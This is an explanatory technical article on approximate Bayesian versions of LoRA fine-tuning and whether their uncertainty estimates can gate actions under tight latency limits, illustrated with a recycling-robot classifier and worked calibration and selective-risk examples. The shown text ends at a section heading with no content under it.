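# Can uncertainty from approximate Bayesian fine-tuning be trusted to gate decisions under tight time limits?

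## What it means to gate an action on predictive uncertainty

Approximate Bayesian fine-tuning adapts a large pretrained model to a new task and produces a probability distribution over the adapted weights, where ordinary fine-tuning produces a single set. The spread of this distribution provides an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. Engineers can gate actions on that estimate by letting the system act when uncertainty is low and handing the case to a fallback when it is high. The gate helps only if the estimate is high where the model tends to be wrong and is ready in time to act.

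### From a photograph to an action

Suppose a robot arm at a recycling plant sorts items that pass under it on a belt. A camera photographs each item, and a classifier labels it glass or plastic. The arm must start moving within 100 milliseconds of the photograph, because after that the item is out of reach. This limit is its latency budget, the longest time a system may take between receiving an input and acting on it. If the arm stays still (the deferral), the item travels on to a person who sorts it by hand (the fallback).

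A bottle arrives, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.92 for glass and 0.08 for plastic. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the larger probability, here 0.08. The engineers have set a threshold of 0.10, so the arm picks up the bottle and drops it in the glass bin. The classifier gives the next item, a scratched jar, a probability of 0.68 for glass. Its score is 0.32, above the threshold, so the arm lets it go by.

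Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, write this rule for robots in general as

$$\pi_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(x) \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u(x)$ is the score of input $x$, $\tau$ is the threshold, and 1 means act. The rule leaves open where the score comes from. It could be the gap between the two largest probabilities, or the disagreement among several models. The fallback can vary too. In *ReDAct* (2026), a method for language-model agents, a small model proposes each action and a larger model takes over when the score is too high.

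High uncertainty alone is a poor reason to defer, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deferral helps only when the model's expected loss exceeds the fallback's expected loss plus the loss from asking. If the person who receives the jar can't tell scratched glass from scratched plastic either, deferring to them doesn't help.

### Why fine-tuning on little data makes a model overconfident

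Suppose the plant's classifier began as a general vision-language model, which the engineers fine-tuned on a few hundred labelled photographs. The usual cheap method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A neural network works largely by multiplying its inputs by big matrices of weights. LoRA leaves a chosen matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

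$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer and $h$ its output. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, engineers can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

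Standard LoRA ends with one $A$ and one $B$, and after training on little data its probabilities tend to be too extreme. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation, though they don't claim to have proved it. Once a network gets nearly all its training cases right, it can still lower the loss by moving its probabilities closer to 1. More extreme probabilities increase the loss on wrong answers, but the network makes almost none on the training set and more on new data.

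The damage can be large. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2-7B on a small set of two-choice common-sense questions called Winogrande. The model answered 67% of the test questions correctly, but its average NLL was 3.15, much worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every answer a probability of 50%.

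This does not happen on every task. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for Bayesian versions of LoRA, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after standard LoRA. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy barely changed (50.2% to 51.3%) while NLL rose from 1.75 to 4.76. On a task of matching equations to plots, for which they could generate unlimited examples, accuracy rose from 67% to 97% and NLL fell from 1.92 to 0.09. In a separate test on Winogrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty metrics than standard LoRA when the training set was small, but the advantage shrank as the set grew.

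### A distribution over the weights

Many different settings of $A$ and $B$ fit a few hundred photographs about equally well, and they can give different answers on a photograph unlike any of those. Standard LoRA keeps one setting and discards the rest. A Bayesian method starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the adapter weights $\theta$ before training, and updates it on the training data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

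$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The result is the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so each method approximates it, for instance by fitting a bell curve around the trained weights. The predictive distribution then averages the model's outputs over the posterior, in practice over $N$ sets of weights drawn from it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \theta_n)$$

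Each $\theta_n$ is a posterior sample, and it usually costs one further pass through the whole model. Samplawski and colleagues use ten.

Having several samples makes it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could. The standard way to split them uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0 for a certain one. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total. The average entropy of the separate predictions is the aleatoric part, and what remains is the epistemic part. With two posterior samples and three items on the belt, the numbers could look like this:

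| Item | Sample 1: glass | Sample 2: glass | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unusual bottle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tinted jar | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

All three items have the same averaged prediction, and if that average is accurate, the arm would be wrong about half the time on each. A gate that used only the epistemic part would still let the arm pick up the blurred item, because its epistemic score is zero. When the only choice is whether to act or defer, total uncertainty seems the safer score. The epistemic part ought to be most useful on unfamiliar inputs, where the samples should disagree.

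The tinted jar shows a weakness in the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The two samples favour different labels, yet the epistemic figure is close to zero because neither prediction is confident. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces this criticism to Wimmer and colleagues (2023) and calls the split a modelling convention. For example, adding a scale under the belt would let the model learn some of what had looked like noise. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a harsher finding by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty perform almost at random once the data contain a non-trivial amount of aleatoric uncertainty.

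### Ten predictions, scored

Suppose the engineers test the classifier on ten items that a person has already sorted.

| Item | Confidence | Score $u$ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | yes |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | no |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | yes |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 | yes |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | yes |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.18 | no |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 | yes |
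| 10 | 0.62 | 0.38 | no |

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

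With bins 0.1 wide, items 1 to 5 have a mean confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.80. For items 6 to 8 these are 0.85 and 0.67, and for items 9 and 10 they are 0.65 and 0.50. The model is overconfident in every bin, and the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin, is 0.165.

**Negative log-likelihood** averages 0.65 over the ten items, barely better than the 0.69 from assigning each option a probability of 0.5. Item 4 contributes almost half of the total because the classifier gave the true material a probability of 0.05.

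**Error ranking** is how well the uncertainty score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. For example, three wrong and seven right predictions make 21 pairs, and if the wrong prediction has the higher score in 16 of them, the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76.

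**Coverage and selective risk** describe the gate itself. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define coverage as the probability that the system acts, and selective risk as its error rate when it does:

$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $g(x)$ is 1 when the system acts and $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake. At the threshold of 0.10, the arm acts on items 1 to 5 and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.20 increases coverage to 80% and selective risk to 25%. Acting on everything gives a risk of 30%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold produces the risk–coverage curve.

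Suppose the engineers now apply temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits (its raw outputs before they become probabilities) by a single number, here 2. Mean confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.75, much closer to the accuracy of 0.70, and NLL improves to 0.55. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order of the items, so the AUROC stays at 0.76. But if the threshold stays at 0.10, the arm now acts only on item 1. Raising the threshold to 0.25 makes it act on the same five items as before, with the same one mistake. Changing the threshold can therefore undo any effect of the better calibration on this gate, which is why Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that a confidence score rank cases coherently.

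ECE can move in the wrong direction on small test sets. Here it worsens from 0.165 to 0.22 because the ten items now spread over five bins, some of which hold a single case. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that ECE is sensitive to binning.

Real models show the same separation between calibration and ranking. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested fast decision models on the video game Doom. Five had accuracies between 54% and 60%, but their AUROCs ran from 0.60 to 0.89, and the models with the lowest ECE had AUROCs in the middle of that range. The highest AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.52 when only decisions within one kind of situation were compared. That model's confidence was high in fights and at doors, where it did well, and low at exits, where it failed. A gate can benefit from these differences between situations, presumably as long as the mix of situations stays the same.

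### When the inputs change

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the possible answers and their relation to the inputs the same. For example, the lamp over the plant's belt may age and make the photographs darker, but the correct label for a photograph of glass is still "glass". Semantic novelty occurs when an input belongs to a class the model never trained on. If somebody throws away a lithium battery, the classifier will be wrong whether it picks "glass" or "plastic".

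Gaus and colleagues tested both on Ego4D, a collection of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, with a classifier for seven kinds of activity. To create covariate shift, they deleted half the frames of each clip. The rank correlation between score and error stayed at about 0.30. With the threshold from clean data, the error rate among accepted clips fell from 38.8% to 11.5%. But even the most confident tenth of predictions on clean clips had an error rate of 19.9%, so the gate was probably accepting very few of the damaged clips. The paper doesn't report what fraction of clips the gate accepted, so the steady correlation is better evidence than the drop in error.

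The test of semantic novelty used activities left out of training. The AUROC for distinguishing unseen from familiar activities was 0.35, well below chance. The classifier's average confidence was 0.74 on the unseen activities and 0.66 on the familiar ones, so a gate would have acted more readily on the clips where no available answer was right. These scores came from a single set of weights, so they don't show whether a posterior would do better.

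### When the answer is late

A deployment is latency-critical when a late answer counts as a wrong one. In *Koa-decision*, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to classify requests with a single output token. The model answers in about half a second, several times faster than the frontier models they compared it with. Half a second is quick for routing customer requests but five times too slow for the arm.

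Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, define the action that actually runs under a deadline $s$:

$$A(s) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ is valid and } L \le s \\ a_{\text{fb}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $L$ its delay and $a_{\text{fb}}$ the fallback. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject simulated laboratory samples with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, after which the system rejected the sample. When the model reasoned before answering, its late answers would have been worth about 0.25 more than the fallback on average, and its punctual ones only about 0.05. The model was slowest where its answers were most valuable. Multiplying the share of punctual answers by the average value of an answer therefore predicted about twice the benefit that the system received.

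This problem should be smaller for a classifier that makes the same number of passes for every input, since a hard photograph takes no longer than an easy one. It returns when the gate passes hard cases to a slower model. In Bailo's experiments, a reasoning model started running when the fast model was uncertain or stuck. If it ran for 12 seconds, 12 seconds of play went by, during which the fast model kept answering. The recycling arm has no time to wait for a second model, so its fallback has to be something it can do at once, like staying still.

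Computing the uncertainty score also takes time. Hu and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds for one pass through GPT-2 medium, a small language model, on 2021 hardware. At that speed, running ten posterior samples one after another takes 200 milliseconds, twice the arm's time limit. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that two samples take about 1.5 times as long as standard LoRA and four take about 2.8 times as long, so either would fit within the limit. The method can also merge the average of its posterior into the model without adding inference time, but that leaves one set of weights and therefore no disagreement between samples to measure.

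### What has to hold for the gate to work

The plant's engineers would need to check three things before relying on a Bayesian score.

1. Does the score rank errors? If wrong predictions score no higher than right ones, no threshold can help.
2. Does its threshold survive a change of conditions? They chose 0.10 on old photographs, and a new lamp or a new kind of packaging can alter both how often the arm moves and how often it is wrong.
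3. Does it arrive in time, with the camera, every pass through the model and the fallback all inside the 100 milliseconds?

On each count the Bayesian score also has a cheap rival. Standard LoRA already yields an uncertainty score after one pass.

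## How Bayesian fine-tuning produces an uncertainty estimate

Bayesian versions of LoRA differ in which weights they make random, how they set the amount of randomness, and what the system must compute when a photograph arrives. Laplace-LoRA and Training-Free Bayesianization add a distribution over weights to a trained adapter, while BLoB, ScalaBL, DALorRA, C-LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA learn one during training.

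### Dropout and ensembles

Researchers usually compare these methods with two older ones. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of a network's internal values to zero at every step to discourage overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass then zeroes a different random subset, so ten passes give ten different predictions. In their benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues use a dropout rate of 0.1 inside the adapter. The engineer picks that rate, and it stays the same however much training data there is, whereas a real posterior would narrow as the data accumulate.

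A deep ensemble is even simpler. Engineers train several adapters from different random seeds, run them all, and average the results. Yang and colleagues used three adapters, and the benchmark used ten. Samplawski and colleagues describe the members as, in principle, samples from the true posterior. That seems generous, because training pushes every member towards a low point of the loss, whereas true posterior samples would also include nearby points with higher loss.

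### Laplace-LoRA: a Gaussian from curvature

Yang and colleagues train the model as usual, then measure how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. The more a small move lowers the probability of the training answers, the more tightly the data constrain the weights and the narrower the posterior.

They start from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for every adapter weight. Call the trained weights $\hat\theta$. Around $\hat\theta$ they replace the logarithm of the posterior by a parabola (a second-order Taylor expansion), and a distribution whose logarithm is a downward parabola is a Gaussian:

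$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $F$ is the Fisher information, which stands in for the curvature of the loss:

$$F = \sum_{x \in D} E_{y}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)^\top\right]$$

The expectation runs over answers $y$ that the model itself would give, weighted by its own probabilities.

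Suppose the recycling plant's adapter had a single weight. Raising it by 1 raises the logit for glass (relative to plastic) by 1 on each of 100 training photographs, and the model gives glass a probability of 0.6 on all of them. Each photograph contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to $F$, so $F$ is 24. With $\lambda = 1$, the posterior variance is 1/25 and the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2. If training had continued until every probability reached 0.99, $F$ would drop to about 1 and the standard deviation would rise to 0.71. When an adapter is overfitted, the curvature $F$ is small, so the width of the posterior depends mostly on $\lambda$.

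That makes the choice of $\lambda$ important. Yang and colleagues choose the value that maximizes the model evidence, which is the probability of the training answers averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation provides a formula for it:

$$p(D) \approx p(D \mid \hat\theta)\, p(\hat\theta)\, (2\pi)^{P/2}\, |\Sigma|^{1/2}$$

where $P$ is the number of adapter weights and $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of $\Sigma$. This needs no validation set, which is useful when there are only a few hundred labelled photographs.

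A real adapter has far too many weights for the full matrix. LLaMA2-7B with rank 8 has about six million, so $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues ignore all correlations between one adapter matrix and another. Within each matrix they approximate $F$ by two factors:

$$F_\ell \approx |D|\; \overline{aa^\top} \otimes \overline{gg^\top}$$

where $a$ is the vector of inputs to matrix $\ell$, $g$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to its outputs, $|D|$ is the number of training examples and the bars are averages over them. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one factor by the whole of the other. One factor is only 8 × 8, but the other can be 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the frozen matrix itself, so they store a low-rank approximation of it. The correlations that survive do seem to matter. When Yang and colleagues kept only the diagonal of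 $F$, the method no longer improved calibration consistently.

At prediction time they don't sample weights at all. They treat the logits $f_\theta(x)$ as a linear function of the weights near $\hat\theta$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J_x(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The matrix $J_x$ holds the gradient of each logit with respect to each adapter weight. A linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian too, so the logits have mean $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ and covariance

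$$\Lambda = J_x \Sigma J_x^\top$$

The system factors $\Lambda$ as $LL^\top$, draws logits $\tilde f = f_{\hat\theta}(x) + L\xi$ with $\xi$ standard Gaussian noise, turns each draw into probabilities, and averages them. Extra draws add almost no computation because the model runs forward only once. Computing $J_x$ is the slow part, since the system has to backpropagate through the model for every new photograph.

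The one-weight adapter from the earlier example, whose weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, might give two new photographs the same logit of 2 for glass, which is a probability of 0.88. For the first photograph, the logit changes by 1 per unit of weight, so its standard deviation is 0.2 and the averaged probability stays at 0.88. For the second, the logit changes by 10 per unit, so its standard deviation is 2 and the averaged probability falls to 0.77. A gate that acts when confidence is at least 0.8 would act only on the first photograph. With standard LoRA, it would act on both, because both would have a probability of 0.88.

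Yang and colleagues also tested a last-layer form, which treats only the adapter on the output layer as random. The formulas are the same, but gradients are needed only for that layer. This form omits uncertainty about how the lower layers turned the photograph into features.

### Training-Free Bayesianization: as much noise as the adapter tolerates

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a gradient-free method that adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter and increases the noise until the model's performance begins to change.

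The noise has to go in evenly. If the engineers added the same amount to every entry of $A$, multiplication by $B$ would magnify it in some directions and shrink it in others. Shi and colleagues therefore compute the singular value decomposition of $B$, which separates directions from magnitudes:

$$B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular and of length 1, and the singular values $d_1, \dots, d_r$ measure how strongly $B$ stretches each direction. The adapter can then take the form $B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A' = V^\top A$, whose product is the same as before. The method keeps $B'$ fixed and makes every entry of $A'$ random:

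$$A'_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\left((V^\top A)_{ij},\ (\sigma_q/d_i)^2\right)$$

With $\sigma_q = 0.02$ and singular values of 4 and 0.5, the two rows of $A'$ get noise of 0.005 and 0.04. Multiplying by $B'$ brings both to 0.02.

One number, $\sigma_q$, now controls the noise in every layer. The method looks for the largest value that leaves the NLL on an "anchor" dataset within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of its original value:

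$$\max \sigma_q \quad \text{such that} \quad |\text{NLL}(\sigma_q) - \text{NLL}(0)| \le \epsilon$$

It does so by binary search, trying a value in the middle of the range and then moving to the upper or lower half. Shi and colleagues mostly set the tolerance to 0.3% of the original NLL and use training data as the anchor. If the NLL started at 0.3000, the search would accept any value that kept it at or below 0.3009. To make a prediction, they draw ten adapters and average the results.

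Shi and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference, the standard technique of fitting a simple distribution to a posterior, under certain conditions, including that the loss curves upwards as noise increases from zero. But the theorem shows only that some tolerance matches each version of the variational problem, so it doesn't justify choosing 0.3% in particular. A relative tolerance also permits very little change in NLL when an adapter has nearly memorized the anchor data, because its NLL there is already tiny. They suggest that overfitted adapters can take a larger tolerance. In practice, the width of this posterior depends as much on the engineer's choice of tolerance as on the data.

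### BLoB: learning the noise during training

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, object that a method applied after training is stuck with whatever weights training produced. Their own method learns the centre and the width together. Every entry of $A$ gets its own Gaussian, independent of the others:

$$q(A) = \prod_{ij} \mathcal{N}(A_{ij};\ M_{ij},\ \Omega_{ij}^2)$$

Training adjusts the means $M$, the standard deviations $\Omega$ and the matrix $B$, which has no distribution over its entries. LoRA normally starts $B$ at zero so that the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the pretrained one. Noise in $B$ would change those initial outputs, and Wang and colleagues argue that averaging out the noise would take an impractical number of samples.

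The training objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\text{ELBO} = E_{q(A)}\left[\log p(D \mid A, B)\right] - \text{KL}\left[q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\right]$$

The expectation rewards adapters that fit the data even with noise in them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior $p(A)$, a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. The bound never exceeds the log evidence, and the gap between them is the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so for a given $B$, raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior. For Gaussians the KL has a simple formula, apart from a constant:

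$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\sum_{ij}\left(M_{ij}^2 + \Omega_{ij}^2\right) - \sum_{ij} \log \Omega_{ij}$$

The expectation has no such formula, so training estimates it by sampling. At each step the algorithm draws a matrix of standard Gaussian noise $E$, sets $A = M + \Omega \circ E$ (where $\circ$ denotes entrywise multiplication), and runs the batch through the model. Because $M$ and $\Omega$ appear explicitly in that sum, ordinary backpropagation can adjust both. One draw per step is enough, partly because random sign flips give each example in the batch its own version of the noise.

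The two terms pull on the noise in opposite directions. The KL has its minimum at $\Omega_{ij} = \sigma_p$, so a weight that the data don't constrain drifts back to the width of the prior. Where noise would damage the fit, the likelihood shrinks it. If the loss is roughly a parabola with curvature $F_{ij}$ in that weight, the best compromise is

$$\Omega_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{F_{ij} + 1/\sigma_p^2}$$

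which is the Laplace formula for a single weight, with $\lambda = 1/\sigma_p^2$. The practical difference is that BLoB's means also move during training, and can settle in a place where the model tolerates noise.

Wang and colleagues also multiply the KL by a weighting factor during training, which is common practice. A smaller factor weakens the pull towards a wide distribution, so the final spread depends partly on a setting unrelated to the data.

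For each prediction, BLoB draws $N$ versions of $A$, usually ten, and averages the outputs. Wang and colleagues list this repeated sampling as a limitation because it makes stable and efficient deployment harder.

### Putting the randomness between B and A

BLoB needs a standard deviation for every entry of $A$, which comes to millions of extra parameters in a seven-billion-parameter model. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, get by with about a thousand. Their method, ScalaBL, inserts a vector $s$ of $r$ random numbers between the two matrices:

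$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A, \qquad s = s_\mu + s_\sigma \circ \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Training learns $s_\mu$ and $s_\sigma$ along with $B$ and $A$, again by maximizing an ELBO. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ components, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$. ScalaBL randomly scales each component, but unlike in BLoB, its sampling can't change which inputs a component responds to.

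DALorRA, from Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, replaces the volume knobs with switches:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}, \quad P(z_j = 1) = \pi_j$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change to the frozen matrix, $b_j$ is column $j$ of $B$ and $a_j$ is row $j$ of $A$. Training learns a separate probability $\pi_j$ for each component, and the KL pulls it towards a common prior value $p_0$:

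$$\text{KL} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \left[\pi_j \log\frac{\pi_j}{p_0} + (1 - \pi_j)\log\frac{1 - \pi_j}{1 - p_0}\right]$$

Gradients can't pass through an on/off switch, so during training Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Gumbel-sigmoid, a smooth approximation with values between 0 and 1. At prediction they draw ten sets of on/off switches. The method resembles dropout, except that it learns the dropout rates. If all eight components of a layer had $\pi_j = 0.9$, all eight would be on in 43% of passes. If training drove every $\pi_j$ to 0 or 1, all passes would be identical, with no disagreement between them.

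Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, let the amount of noise depend on the input. They place a random $r \times r$ matrix $E_x$ in the middle:

$$\Delta W = B E_x A, \qquad E_x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(x),\ \Omega(x)^2\right)$$

In each layer a small neural network takes the $r$ numbers that come out of $A$ and computes a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of $E_x$. A blurred photograph can therefore get more noise than a sharp one. The system samples layer by layer, so noise in an early layer changes the inputs that later layers use to compute their means and standard deviations.

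Rahmati and colleagues present this as a model of aleatoric uncertainty, with the option of adding epistemic uncertainty by putting a distribution over $A$, $B$ or the small network. The training objective reflects this choice. BLoB has one KL term for the whole dataset, which the likelihood outweighs as data accumulate, so the posterior narrows. C-LoRA has one KL term per example, so the pull towards the prior grows with the data and the noise need not shrink. Disagreement between samples therefore means something different in C-LoRA than in BLoB. The standard formula would label C-LoRA's disagreement epistemic, although according to Rahmati and colleagues it is mostly aleatoric.

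### Bayesian-LoRA: inducing matrices and a flow

*Bayesian-LoRA* makes both $A$ and $B$ random but steers them with much smaller matrices. The idea comes from sparse Gaussian processes, where a few "inducing" variables summarize a large random object. Each adapter matrix has its own inducing matrix $U$, which is 9 × 9 in the main experiments. For $A$ the construction is

$$A = T_r\, U\, T_c + \kappa\, \Sigma_A^{1/2} \varepsilon$$

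where $T_r$ and $T_c$ are learned matrices that expand $U$ to the size of $A$, $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of $A$ under the prior once $U$ is known, and $\kappa$ is a learned scale. $B$ has the same form with its own matrices.

A plain Gaussian over $U$ would have a single symmetrical hump. To allow other shapes, the method draws $U_0$ from a Gaussian and passes it through a normalizing flow, a learned invertible function $\psi$ that can stretch and bend the distribution:

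$$U = \psi(U_0), \qquad \log q(U) = \log q_0(U_0) - \log\left|\det J_\psi(U_0)\right|$$

Here $q_0$ is the Gaussian density and $J_\psi$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\psi$. The determinant corrects the density where the function stretches or squeezes space. Training maximizes

$$E\left[\log p(D \mid A, B)\right] - \text{KL}\left[q(U)\,\|\,p(U)\right] - \frac{P}{2}\left(\kappa^2 - 1 - 2\log\kappa\right)$$

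with the KL summed over all inducing matrices and $P$ again the number of adapter weights. The last penalty is zero at $\kappa = 1$ and grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches 0, so training cannot remove the noise for free.

Removing the flow lowered accuracy on a set of elementary science questions by 2.6 points and worsened NLL from 0.49 to 0.58, while ECE rose only from 5.7% to 5.8%. The training recipe also uses label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. This tends to reduce confidence by itself, so some of the method's reduction in confidence may not come from its posterior.

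The table compares the methods for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 8$ (and 8 × 8 inducing matrices).

| Method | Random part | Random numbers | What sets the spread | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Values entering the adapter | 4,096 switches | A fixed rate | 10 passes |
| Deep ensemble | All of $A$ and $B$ | 65,536 | Differences between training runs | 1 pass per adapter |
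| Laplace-LoRA | All of $A$ and $B$ | 65,536 | Curvature and $\lambda$ | 1 pass plus gradients |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | All of $A'$ | 32,768 | Tolerance on the anchor data | 10 passes |
| BLoB | All of $A$ | 32,768 | ELBO | 10 passes |
| ScalaBL | Vector $s$ | 8 | ELBO | 10 passes |
| DALorRA | Switches $z$ | 8 | ELBO | 10 passes |
| C-LoRA | Matrix $E_x$ | 64 | ELBO, through a network that takes the input | 10 passes |
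| Bayesian-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | 65,536, steered by 128 | ELBO | 2 or 4 passes |

### From several predictions to one score

All of these methods end with $N$ sets of class probabilities, $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and a gate needs one number. Write $\bar p$ for their average and $\hat y$ for the class that $\bar p$ favours. There are four common scores:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| One minus the largest probability | $1 - \bar p(\hat y)$ |
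| Entropy of the average | $H(\bar p)$ |
| Mutual information | $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)$ |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(p_n(\hat y) - \bar p(\hat y)\right)^2$ |

Mutual information is the epistemic part of the entropy split introduced earlier. In information theory, it is the amount of information, in bits, that the correct answer would reveal about the weights. The variance also measures disagreement, but only about the favoured class. Standard LoRA has a single set of weights, so it can supply only the other two scores.

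The largest probability and the entropy always rank inputs the same way when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are three. For example, an average of (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 1.00 bit and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has 1.37 bits, so the second is more uncertain by entropy but less uncertain by largest probability. If all that matters for the gate is whether the top answer is right, the largest probability is the more direct choice.

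Entropy and mutual information can disagree even with two classes. Suppose three posterior samples give these probabilities of glass for a crushed cup and a perfume bottle:

| | Crushed cup | Perfume bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Sample 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Sample 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| One minus the largest probability | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 0.97 | 0.76 |
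| Average entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.002 | 0.056 |

The cup has the higher entropy, but the bottle has about fifty times as much mutual information, so the two measures disagree about which item is more uncertain. If the arm may pick up only one of them and the averages are accurate, a gate based on entropy selects the bottle and is wrong 22% of the time, while a gate based on mutual information selects the cup and is wrong 40%.

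Mutual information is better suited to choosing which unlabelled examples a person should label next, which is how Samplawski and colleagues use it in their benchmark. For that purpose, the bottle is the right choice because its label would settle a disagreement between the samples' predictions, while the model would learn little from the cup's label.

The bottle's figures also depend heavily on which samples happened to be drawn. If the third sample had been 0.99, the average would have been 0.96 and a gate with a threshold of 0.10 would have let the arm move. With this much spread, the standard error of the average is about 0.17 for three samples and about 0.09 for ten. A system that draws fresh samples every time could act on a photograph and then defer on the same photograph a second later. Engineers can prevent that by drawing the sets of weights once and reusing them, but the error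 from using so few sets remains.

### What the approximations leave out

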